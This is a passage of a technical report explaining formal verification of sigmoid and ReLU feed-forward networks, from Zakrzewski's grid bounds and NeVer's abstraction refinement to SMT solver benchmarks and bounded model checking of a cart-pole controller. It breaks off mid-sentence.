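# Formal verification of feed-forward neural networks, from sigmoid to ReLU: methods, early results and scaling limits

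## What it means to verify a neural network

To formally verify a neural network is to prove by computation that it behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set, or to find an input on which it does not. Running the network on examples cannot prove this, because the inputs are real numbers and the set usually contains infinitely many of them. The methods come from program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) dates the first attempts at similar proofs for neural networks to the early 2000s, mostly for use in aircraft. Interest grew quickly after 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to an input could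 make an accurate network give a wrong answer.

Turing could check his factorial routine against the mathematical definition of factorial. Nobody has such a definition of a picture of a cat, so Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for networks. Ehlers (2017) notes in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that no formula separates a handwritten 2 from a 7 in every common style, which is why people train a network to do it. Verifiers instead check a *property*, a condition linking a set of allowed inputs to the outputs the network must give on them. A property covers only part of what a user wants from the network, but it can be written down.

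### Layers and activation functions

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, with no loops. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed *activation function*. Write v₀ for the input vector and vᵢ for the values in layer i. Then

vᵢ = f(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector bᵢ holds the biases, and f acts on each component separately. The last layer usually leaves f out, so that a network with m layers after the input gives y = Wₘvₘ₋₁ + bₘ. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts after training and treats them as constants.

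This report mainly concerns two activation functions. The *sigmoid*, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU has two *phases*. It is active when its output equals its input and inactive when its output is zero. Both are true at z = 0.

The activation function f makes verification hard. Without it, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single layer with different constants. A network of any depth would reduce to one layer in the same way, and the question of whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output would become a system of linear inequalities, which computers solve efficiently. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a solver for ReLU networks, attributes the difficulty to activation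 functions making the problem non-linear and non-convex. Non-convex means that a point halfway between two valid input-output pairs may not itself be valid, and the efficient methods for linear problems rely on that point being valid.

### The search for a counterexample

A property consists of a precondition on the input x and a postcondition on the output y. It holds if every x that meets the precondition gives a y that meets the postcondition. Verifiers search for a *counterexample*, an x that meets the precondition but whose y breaks the postcondition. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and the solver normally supplies it. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property is proved.

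Most tools accept only linear constraints on inputs and outputs. As Ehlers points out, conditions that contain "or" can still be encoded in the network itself, as extra units whose final output is non-negative exactly when the condition holds. Until 2020 each tool had its own file format for such queries, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). A shared language called VNN-LIB has since replaced these formats. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language a precise grammar and semantics, and supports queries about hidden layers or about several networks at once.

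One common kind of property is a safety condition on inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues used properties of the ACAS Xu networks, 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft as input and scores five advisories, with the lowest score marking the best one. One property concerns a distant, slow intruder. If the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The verifier searches that region for an input that produces a score above 1,500.

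Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient because any number of simulations checks only finitely many inputs, while the region contains a continuum of them, and a fault could lie between any two tested inputs. Testing can establish SAT by finding a counterexample, but it can never establish UNSAT.

The other common kind of property is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ receives the same label as x. This norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs fill a box around x, which is easy to describe with linear inequalities. The postcondition compares the labels' scores. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) expresses this comparison by adding a layer that subtracts every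 other label's score from the original label's score. The property holds if no difference is negative for any allowed input. For one ACAS Xu network and one arbitrarily chosen input, Katz and colleagues proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05.

Robustness is the most studied property. Albarghouthi attributes this to its being generic, since one can state it for any classifier without knowing anything about the task. Because the property doesn't depend on the task, a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the box still counts as robust there. The proof also applies only to inputs inside the box.

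### A network with two ReLUs

A very small network is enough to show most of the ideas at work. It has one input x, two hidden ReLUs that receive x and −x, and an output that adds them up:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

All biases are zero. For x = 0.5 the hidden values are 0.5 and 0, and for x = −0.5 they are 0 and 0.5, so y is 0.5 both times. The network computes the absolute value, y = |x|. It is the running example in *Reluplex*, where Katz and colleagues state that the output is always identical to the input, which is true only for x ≥ 0. Their worked query takes x from [0, 1], so the error does not affect it. The network's input-output pairs form a non-convex set, since it contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 1).

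One property to verify is that y < 1.5 whenever x lies in [−1, 1]. A counterexample would be an x in that interval with y ≥ 1.5. The network has two ReLUs with two phases each, which gives four cases, and the network is linear within each case.

| ReLU on x | ReLU on −x | Inputs in [−1, 1] that fit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | y = x |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | y = −x |
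| active | active | x = 0 | y = 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | y = 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT and the property is proved, for all the infinitely many inputs in the interval.

*Interval arithmetic* takes much less computation. It replaces the value of each input and unit with a range that is sure to contain it. The lower end of a weighted sum uses the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights; the upper end uses the reverse. The sigmoid and the ReLU never decrease, so applying them to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the output range. One pass through the layers gives bounds on every unit. In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], and y therefore lies in [0, 2].

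The true range is [0, 1]. The upper bound of 2 is loose because the last addition allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, although h₁ = 1 requires x = 1 and h₂ = 1 requires x = −1. Interval arithmetic does not track that both values depend on the same x. It is a *relaxation*, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. The bound y ≤ 2 proves that y < 2.5 but cannot show whether y < 1.5.

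*Splitting* the input interval at 0 fixes this. For x in [0, 1], the second ReLU's input is never positive, so h₂ = 0 and interval arithmetic gives y in [0, 1]. By symmetry, [−1, 0] gives the same range, so the property holds on the whole interval. Before the split, both ReLUs were *unstable*, meaning that the known bounds allowed either phase, but on each half the bounds determine the phase of both.

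### Linear programs, SAT solvers and SMT solvers

Larger networks need software for these steps, and verifiers mostly build on three existing tools.

A *linear program* (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function over the points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Often a verifier only needs to know whether any such point exists. Once a solver has chosen a phase for every ReLU, the whole network can be written as a linear program. An active ReLU adds the constraints output = input and input ≥ 0, and an inactive one adds output = 0 and input ≤ 0. Some algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time, but Ehlers notes that the older simplex algorithm is often faster in practice, even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

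A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each of which joins true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and searches for values that make every clause true. The solver guesses a value for one variable and then works out which other values must follow. If only one term in a clause can still be true, for example, that term must be true. If the forced values contradict each other, the solver identifies the guesses that caused the contradiction, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. It stops when every variable has a value without contradiction (SAT) or when no change of guess can remove a contradiction (UNSAT). These learned clauses greatly shorten the search, because a single contradiction may rule out a vast number of combinations that the solver has not yet tried.

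An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines such a search with a solver for arithmetic. Leofante and colleagues give a small example with two real numbers: x ≥ y, and either y > 0 or x > 0, and y ≤ 0. The SMT solver first replaces the arithmetic constraints with letters, giving "A, and (B or C), and not B". The SAT part finds the assignment A true, B false, C true. The arithmetic part then checks whether x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 can hold together, and they can, for instance with x = 1 and y = 0. If they had conflicted, the arithmetic part would have given the SAT part a new clause ruling out the conflicting combination. A ReLU fits this scheme naturally because it can be written as an "or" between its two phases.

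Checking every combination can be impractical because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of them, which is four for the example above and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. Many need not be checked; in the example, for instance, two of the four arise only at x = 0. But Katz and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers still face exponential growth in practice on all but very small networks. They also proved the problem NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

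### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the bound y ≤ 2 illustrates. Solving a linear program for each of the 2ⁿ phase combinations is sound and complete, but impractical for large n. Testing a million inputs and then reporting that the property holds is not sound.

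Definitions of completeness vary slightly between authors. Szász and colleagues call a method complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that standard, a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though badly unsound.

Even a sound verifier's proof may not hold for the network that runs on a computer. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the running network uses floating-point numbers, and rounding makes its results depend on the order of operations. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular order or precision of arithmetic triggers, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Because the networks were deliberately malicious, this does not show that ordinary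 proofs are usually wrong in deployment.

It is not known whether sigmoid networks can have a complete verifier, one that is always correct and always terminates. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so the network cannot be split into a finite number of linear programs. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that such a verifier exists for a family of activation functions including the sigmoid if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists. The known positive answer, which Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) derive anew in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about how numbers relate to their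 exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) contains a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and an argument that it is also decidable for deeper networks if one loosens every constraint by a small amount δ.

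## Sigmoid networks for a robot arm, 2010 to 2012, and the twenty-neuron limit

No known algorithm is guaranteed to settle every question about a sigmoid network, but bounds on how fast the sigmoid can rise are often enough to prove a particular property. Aerospace engineers were the first to use these bounds.

### Zakrzewski's grid

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, credit Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aerospace company Goodrich, with the first method for verifying simple networks with one hidden layer. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, wanted to replace large look-up tables in flight software with trained networks. The fullest account is his US patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, filed on 16 December 1999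 according to its European version, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003). In its main example, a table gives the quantity of fuel in an aircraft's tank from three numbers that describe the fuel's surface. With 20 entries per input, the table holds 8,000 values. A network with n inputs and m hidden neurons needs nm + 2m + 1 values, or 51 for three inputs and ten hidden neurons.

Neural networks were kept out of aircraft because they were considered unpredictable. Zakrzewski argued that only training is unpredictable, and that because a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, certifying it should be no harder than certifying the lookup table it replaces. The method therefore analyzes only the trained network. It computes bounds, valid over the whole box of allowed inputs, on the network's output and on the difference between that output and the table's.

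It divides the box into small cells with a uniform grid and runs the network at every grid point. Between grid points it relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number K such that |f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖ for any two inputs v and z. Such a number follows directly from the weights. If aₖ is the vector of weights going into hidden neuron k and cₖ is the weight going out of it, then

K = s · Σₖ |cₖ| ‖aₖ‖

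is large enough, where s is the steepest slope of the activation function. For the sigmoid s is 1/4, the slope at zero.

Suppose that a cell with one input has length d, and that the output is y₁ at its left end and y₂ at its right end. Moving inward from either end, the output can rise no faster than a line of slope K. The two lines cross at height (y₁ + y₂)/2 + Kd/2, and the output cannot exceed that height anywhere in the cell. For the sigmoid itself on [0, 0.5], the end values are 0.5 and about 0.622 and K is 0.25, so the upper bound is 0.624, compared with a true maximum of 0.622.

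The largest upper bound over all cells is a sound upper bound for the network, and the smallest lower bound is a sound lower bound. If the bounds are too loose, the user chooses a finer grid and repeats the procedure. To bound the difference between the network and the table, Zakrzewski also used the slopes at the grid points and a bound on how fast the slopes change. This requires an activation function with a second derivative, which the ReLU lacks, so Bunel and colleagues left the method out of their comparison.

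The grid method's weakness is that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 points along each input, a network with three inputs needs a million evaluations and a network with six needs a trillion. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, acknowledged that this growth confined the method to networks with few inputs, and proposed random testing as an alternative. The number of random tests does not depend on the number of inputs. If a network failed on at least one input in a thousand, the chance of passing 3,000 independent random tests would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Passing all 3,000 is therefore good evidence that failures are rarer than that, but it does not give the guarantee that the grid provided.

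Leofante and colleagues do not count Zakrzewski's work as automated verification because they consider it analytical, not algorithmic. They credit the first automated verification to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who are two of Leofante's three co-authors. The distinction is slight, since Zakrzewski's patent contains flowcharts for a computer program that calculates the bounds. The 2010 paper introduced the use of a logical solver, which can determine automatically which parts of a problem need attention.

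### Boxes in place of the sigmoid

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids and one output:

ν(x) = Σⱼ cⱼσ(yⱼ) + d, where yⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ.

Pulina and Tacchella called a network safe if its output ν(x) satisfied l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h for every input x in a given box. They checked this with HySAT, an SMT solver. Because they wanted to give it only linear constraints, they had to replace the sigmoid with a simpler approximation.

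They replaced the sigmoid curve with a row of boxes, each of width p. Since the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, the curve rises by at most p/4 across a box. If a neuron's input z lies between kp and (k + 1)p for some whole number k, the *abstract* neuron may output anything from σ(kp) to σ(kp) + p/4. At the far left, where the sigmoid is below p/4, the allowed range is [0, p/4], and at the far right it is [1 − p/4, 1]. HySAT can handle these boxes because each one only requires the output to lie between two constants when z lies between two others.

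With p = 0.5, the sigmoid runs from 0.5 to about 0.622 for z from 0 up to 0.5, and the box runs from 0.5 to 0.625. The fit is close because the curve is steepest there. Further out, the boxes fit less closely. Between 1.5 and 1.9, the sigmoid rises only from 0.818 to 0.870, but its box reaches 0.943.

An *abstract network* is the original network with its sigmoids replaced by boxes, each containing the section of curve it replaces. It uses interval arithmetic to compute an output range from a range for each input. Because the boxes contain the curve, the output range contains every output the real network can produce from those inputs. If that range lies within [l, h], so do all the real outputs, which makes the method sound.

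The converse fails, because the boxes allow outputs that the real network never gives. An input may break the property in the abstract network and not in the real one, and Pulina and Tacchella call it a *spurious counterexample*. Their tool, NeVer (for Neural networks Verifier), deals with these in a loop:

1. It builds the abstract network for the current p and asks HySAT for a box of inputs on which the abstract output can leave [l, h].
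2. If HySAT answers UNSAT, the network is safe and the loop ends.
3. If HySAT answers SAT, NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint of the inputs that HySAT found. If the real output also leaves [l, h], the network is unsafe and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. NeVer divides p by a fixed number r and goes back to the first step.

A network with a single neuron illustrates the loop. Its output is σ(x) for x in [0, 0.4], the upper limit is 0.61, p starts at 0.5, and r = 1.1. The true maximum is σ(0.4), about 0.599, so the network is safe. In the first round the box reaches 0.625, which exceeds the limit. The midpoint x = 0.2 gives a real output of about 0.55, so the counterexample is spurious. In the second round p is about 0.455 and the box reaches 0.614, still too high. In the third round p is about 0.413 and the box reaches 0.603, which proves the property.

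For a network with several neurons, HySAT can find tighter bounds than one pass of interval arithmetic because it can split an input's range and analyze each piece separately, as in the two-ReLU example above.

Pulina and Tacchella adapted the loop from *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a standard technique in hardware and software verification that uses the spurious counterexample to find which part of the abstraction is too coarse. NeVer instead shrinks every box of every neuron by the same factor, so Pulina and Tacchella call their version counterexample-*triggered*.

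Reducing p in the loop does not always give ranges that lie inside the old ones, although they write that it does, because the new boxes start at different places. For z = 0.5, the range is [0.622, 0.747] with p = 0.5 and [0.612, 0.725] with the next p, 0.455, so the new range is narrower but extends below the old one. This does not affect soundness. The algorithm is also not complete in the sense used here, although they call it complete. If the limit in the example were exactly σ(0.4), the network would be safe, but the top of the box would lie slightly above the limit for every p and the loop would run forever. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, list the method as incomplete.

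### The robot arm

The test case was a PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six joints. The network took the six joint angles and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It had three hidden neurons, giving it 25 weights and biases. Pulina and Tacchella trained it on 141 examples from a simulator, all with the tip between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, which they considered the safe region. Training took 0.64 seconds. They estimated the error by leaving out each example in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. The typical (root mean square) error was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123, which they considered very satisfactory.

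They wanted to prove that the network would never predict a position outside the safe region. Starting from p = 0.5 and r = 1.1, they tried wider and wider output ranges until NeVer could prove that the network's output stayed within one.

| Output range (metres) | Result | Rounds of the loop | Total time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.350 to 0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| −0.450 to 0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
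| −0.550 to 0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| −0.575 to 0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| −0.600 to 0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.650 to 0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

For some joint angles, the network predicts a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre, although none of its training examples lay beyond 0.35. The tightest range they could prove, 0.575 metres, was 64 percent wider than the one they wanted. Bounds closest to the network's true maximum took longest to check. The proof for 0.575 needed boxes about 0.19 wide, while the original width of 0.5 was enough for 0.6.

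These times are short, but they depend heavily on p. Pulina and Tacchella repeated the easiest check in the table, −0.65 to 0.65, with smaller starting values of p. The solver needed only one round in each run, so the whole difference in time comes from the size of the boxes.

| p | Variables in HySAT's encoding | Clauses | HySAT's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
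| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 seconds (about 27 hours) |

For a network with three hidden neurons, making the boxes a hundred times narrower made the check more than 700,000 times slower, because each neuron then had many more boxes. The sigmoid has about 8 boxes between its two flat ends when p is 0.5, 175 when p is 0.05 and 2,700 when p is 0.005. Each neuron can be in any of its boxes, so three neurons have up to about 500, 5 million and 20 billion combinations. HySAT evidently avoids checking most of them, but each added neuron still multiplies the number of combinations.

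Zakrzewski's method and Pulina and Tacchella's both use the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4, but Zakrzewski divided the ranges of the inputs, whereas Pulina and Tacchella divided the ranges of the hidden neurons. The computation therefore multiplies with each added input in Zakrzewski's method and with each added hidden neuron in Pulina and Tacchella's. Zakrzewski's grid is better for a fuel gauge with three inputs and dozens of neurons, while Pulina and Tacchella's boxes suit the robot arm, which has six inputs and three neurons.

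### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

A spurious counterexample marks an input where the network comes close to breaking the property but does not break it. Pulina and Tacchella guessed that such inputs would make useful training examples. They took the first spurious counterexample from the check of −0.575 to 0.575, used the simulator to find the true position, added this one example to the original 141 and trained a new network. NeVer proved that the new network stays within ±0.4 metres.

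For comparison, Pulina and Tacchella trained ten other networks, each with one extra example at random joint angles. The best range that NeVer could prove for these was ±0.47 and the worst ±0.6. Adding a second spurious counterexample brought the range down to ±0.355, compared with ±0.4 to ±0.56 for ten more networks with random examples. Spurious counterexamples gave better results than random examples both times, but the test covered only one robot arm and two added examples, and Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation. They also found that after an example was added, NeVer sometimes could no longer prove a range that it had proved before.

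In the first of these examples, the simulator put the tip at 0.17 metres and the original network put it at 0.484 metres. The error of 0.314 metres is more than twice the largest that statistical testing had found.

Usually no simulator is available, since people train networks to approximate unknown functions. In an automatic version of the repair, NeVer therefore labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output, adds it to the training data, trains a new network and shrinks p, all within the loop. This version took 3.11 seconds to prove a range of ±0.45, which is 28 percent wider than the target instead of 64 percent. When Pulina and Tacchella kept p fixed at 0.5 and relied on retraining alone, proving the same range took 36 rounds and 59 seconds, and the added examples equaled a quarter of the original data.

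Surprisingly, a network can improve by training on its own outputs. Pulina and Tacchella argue that this works because the network is already an accurate approximation, so most of its outputs are good labels. The example above is an exception, because the network's own label would have been 0.484 metres, and training on it would have repeated the error in the new network.

*NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) describes the original NeVer as the first package to combine learning, verification and repair of neural networks. The tool is still in development. *NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version that lets users design, train and verify a network, and compares this version with newer verifiers.

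### Clamping and local safety

The computer scientist Lindsey Kuper found the property uninteresting. In *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, a post on the blog decomposition.al, Kuper wrote that if the output has to stay in a certain range, one can add a last step that clamps it to that range. Any prediction above 0.35 metres would become 0.35, and the property would hold without verification.

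Clamping would guarantee the range property, but it would not have made the robot arm's network correct. Where the true position was 0.17 metres and the network predicted 0.484, the clamped prediction would be 0.35, which is still wrong by 0.18 metres but no longer looks suspicious. Searching for outputs outside the range is useful here mainly because it finds errors, which clamping would hide. A proof that the outputs stay in a plausible range is less useful, because a network that always predicted zero would also pass.

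Kuper had other doubts. Ordinary geometry gives the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles, so nobody needs a neural network to compute it. Retraining inside the loop is practical only if training takes a second, and by the time of the post large networks took days or weeks to train. It was also unclear what safety would mean for a network that sorts inputs into categories, since its output is not a quantity with a sensible range.

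In their 2012 paper, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*, Pulina and Tacchella moved to a stronger property, which they called *local safety*. As Kuper understands it, an input close to a training example must give an output close to that example's output. Clamping the output cannot enforce this, because the acceptable range differs from one example to the next. Local safety applies to networks that predict quantities, and its counterpart for classifiers is local robustness, which later work studied. According to Leofante and colleagues, the 2012 paper also covered a global condition on the network's sensitivity. The robot arm task was harder too. The network received the positions and velocities of the joints and predicted internal forces and torques, taking gravity and the arm's inertia into account. Kuper thought this function much more difficult to work out by hand.

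### Where the figure of twenty neurons comes from

HySAT was one of several solvers that could handle such constraints. In 2011 Pulina and Tacchella tried SMT solvers on the formulas their method produces and found that these were hard for the best solvers of the time. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) presented a more extensive comparison as a challenge to SMT solver developers. They encoded an entire network as one formula, a Boolean combination of linear constraints, and gave it to the solver.

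The limit of 20 hidden neurons often cited in later work comes from the 2012 paper. Katz and colleagues, introducing Reluplex in 2017, write that earlier dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes, and elsewhere in the same paper that Pulina and Tacchella handled at most 20 hidden nodes. Leofante and colleagues put the number of activation functions "in the order of tens". The 2010 network had only three hidden neurons. Some authors mention a network of six nodes, but they may have counted the 2010 network's six inputs.

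Twenty neurons is the largest network size in a set of experiments, not a sharp threshold. The time a check takes depends on the number of neurons, the width of the boxes, and how close the network comes to violating the property. Even with three neurons, it ranged from a fraction of a second to 27 hours. The twenty-neuron figure is also specific to one method, in which a general-purpose solver receives the whole network at once and uses no techniques designed for neural networks. HySAT's successor, iSAT3, later verified sigmoid controllers this way, and Katz and colleagues later compared general-purpose solvers with their own on ReLU networks.

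### The same approach in 2023

SMT solvers improved a great deal over the following decade, and Guidotti and colleagues tested whether they had become good enough to verify neural networks. They trained fifteen networks to predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine measurements. The networks had five shapes: one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two hidden layers of 16 and 8 or of 32 and 16. For each shape, they trained one network with ReLUs, one with sigmoids and one with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

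The property, which was close to local safety, required that no output move by δ or more if no input moves by more than ε from a given point. With three values of ε (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two of δ (0.1 and 1), there were 30 questions for each activation function, and the solvers had an hour for each question. This time Guidotti and colleagues used no boxes and wrote the sigmoid exactly, with an exponential, which only two of the four solvers accept.

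| Solver | ReLU, solved of 30 | Sigmoid, solved of 30 | Hyperbolic tangent, solved of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathSAT | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Z3 | 26 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices2 | 26 | not supported | not supported |

The size limit for sigmoid networks had barely increased. MathSAT solved seven questions, and the largest network involved had 32 hidden neurons. MathSAT solved only the question with the smallest ε for that network, in 1,475 seconds. All seven questions were easy because they had δ = 1. Guidotti and colleagues had scaled the motor data to a range only one or two units wide, so the property allowed an output to move across half of that range or more. With δ = 0.1, no solver answered any question about a sigmoid network.

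The same solvers did much better on ReLU networks with the same shapes and data, so most of the difficulty must come from the exponential in the sigmoid. But they were still near their limit, and all four failed on the network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons when ε was 0.1 and δ was 1.

Finding counterexamples was also far easier than proving that none existed. Every ReLU question with δ = 0.1 had a counterexample, even when the inputs could move by only 0.001, and every solved question with δ = 1 ended in a proof. For the network with 64 neurons and ε = 0.1, Yices2 found a counterexample for δ = 0.1 in 0.04 seconds. It could not settle δ = 1 within the hour, and MathSAT took 48 minutes to prove that case.

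### Merging neurons

Pulina and Tacchella's abstraction simplified each neuron but kept all of them, and every refinement enlarged the formula. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020) returned to the abstraction-refinement loop with a different kind of abstraction. They merged neurons to make the network smaller, then passed the result to an existing verifier for ReLU networks.

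Suppose that two ReLUs in a later layer receive u and v, and that the output adds them up:

y = ReLU(2u − v) + ReLU(1.8u − 1.1v).

Since u and v come from ReLUs themselves, they are never negative. To merge the two neurons, one takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, which gives 2 and −1, and adds the outgoing weights, 1 and 1. The merged network computes

y′ = 2 · ReLU(2u − v).

The input of the merged neuron is at least as large as that of either original neuron, so y′ is never smaller than y. For u = v = 1, y is 1.7 and y′ is 2. If a verifier proves that y′ never exceeds 2.5, then y never exceeds 2.5 either. If the limit is 1.8, the point u = v = 1 violates this limit in the merged network but not in the original, so it is a spurious counterexample, which can be eliminated by undoing the merge.

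This rule works for neurons that push the output up, but those that push it down need the smaller weights instead. Many neurons do both, through different paths, so Elboher and colleagues first split each neuron into up to four copies, each pushing the output in only one direction. They then merge copies of the same kind, verify the small network, and split merged neurons again when a counterexample is spurious. They use the counterexample to choose which neurons to split, which NeVer's loop did not attempt.

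The verifier now checks the coarsest network first, which takes the least computation because that network is the smallest. Refinement also terminates, because enough splits restore the original network, apart from the extra copies. The loop is therefore complete whenever the verifier is. It saves time only if it reaches an answer before then. If the merged networks keep producing spurious counterexamples, the loop has to solve many verification problems instead of one.

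Later work tried to reduce this risk. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2023) relaxed and refined the property together with the network. The resulting small networks were accurate enough to need fewer refinements, and the researchers report that their method is significantly faster than the 2020 one. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) extended the idea to the convolutional networks common in image recognition. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) developed another version that aims for exact answers on larger networks.

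## Sigmoid controllers inside a control loop, 2015 to 2022

The network for the robot arm only made predictions. When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Errors can build up as this loop repeats, so a bound on a single output does not prove that the machine stays safe. Proving safety requires a model of the machine as well as the network.

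### A pole on a cart

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) used a standard exercise from control theory. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that moves left and right on a rail. The pole starts almost upright, and the controller has to push the cart to a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of sigmoids. It takes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and returns the force on the cart. Ehlers gives the network's size as 26 nodes.

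Scheibler and colleagues used *bounded model checking*, a technique that writes a fixed number of time steps into one formula. If s₀ is the starting state and sₖ is the state after k steps, the formula is

start(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and … and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and bad(sₖ).

Each "step" contains a full copy of the network and the equations of motion. UNSAT means no allowed starting state leads to a bad state after exactly k steps. Longer runs need a longer formula, and no value of k covers all future time.

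The cart and pole move according to differential equations, which the solver did not support. Scheibler and colleagues replaced them with the approximation from the program that had trained the network. This approximation divides each 20-millisecond time step into ten smaller ones. The solver's language also has no loops, so they had to write out all ten, which took more than 400 constraints. Because the constraints describe the approximation, a proof applies to the simulated cart and does not account for any difference between the simulated and real motion.

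### Interval constraint propagation

The solver was iSAT3, a successor to HySAT, which Pulina and Tacchella had used for the robot arm. iSAT3 accepts exponentials and cosines directly, so the sigmoid needs no boxes. It keeps an interval for every real variable and repeatedly removes parts of these intervals that cannot contain a solution. This method, *interval constraint propagation*, works on one constraint at a time.

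Suppose h = x + y, with h in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10]. The sum lies in [5, 13], so h must lie in [5, 9]. Rearranging the constraint gives y = h − x, which lies in [2, 8], so y must lie in [4, 8]. The range of x stays the same. If instead h had to equal 3 while x lay in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 1], the sum could not exceed 2, and the solver would learn a clause from this contradiction.

When propagation makes no more progress, iSAT3 can split an interval and continue with one half. It stops splitting once the intervals are very small. If it has found no contradiction by then, it may return a small box as a *candidate solution*. Each constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but no single point may satisfy them all, so iSAT3 is incomplete. Its UNSAT answers are still sound because it rounds every interval outward.

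### Why one time step needed 47,000 variables

iSAT3 propagates only through *primitive constraints*, which contain a single operation. It breaks every formula into such pieces and adds a new variable for each intermediate result. A neuron that computes y = σ(2a − 3b), for example, becomes

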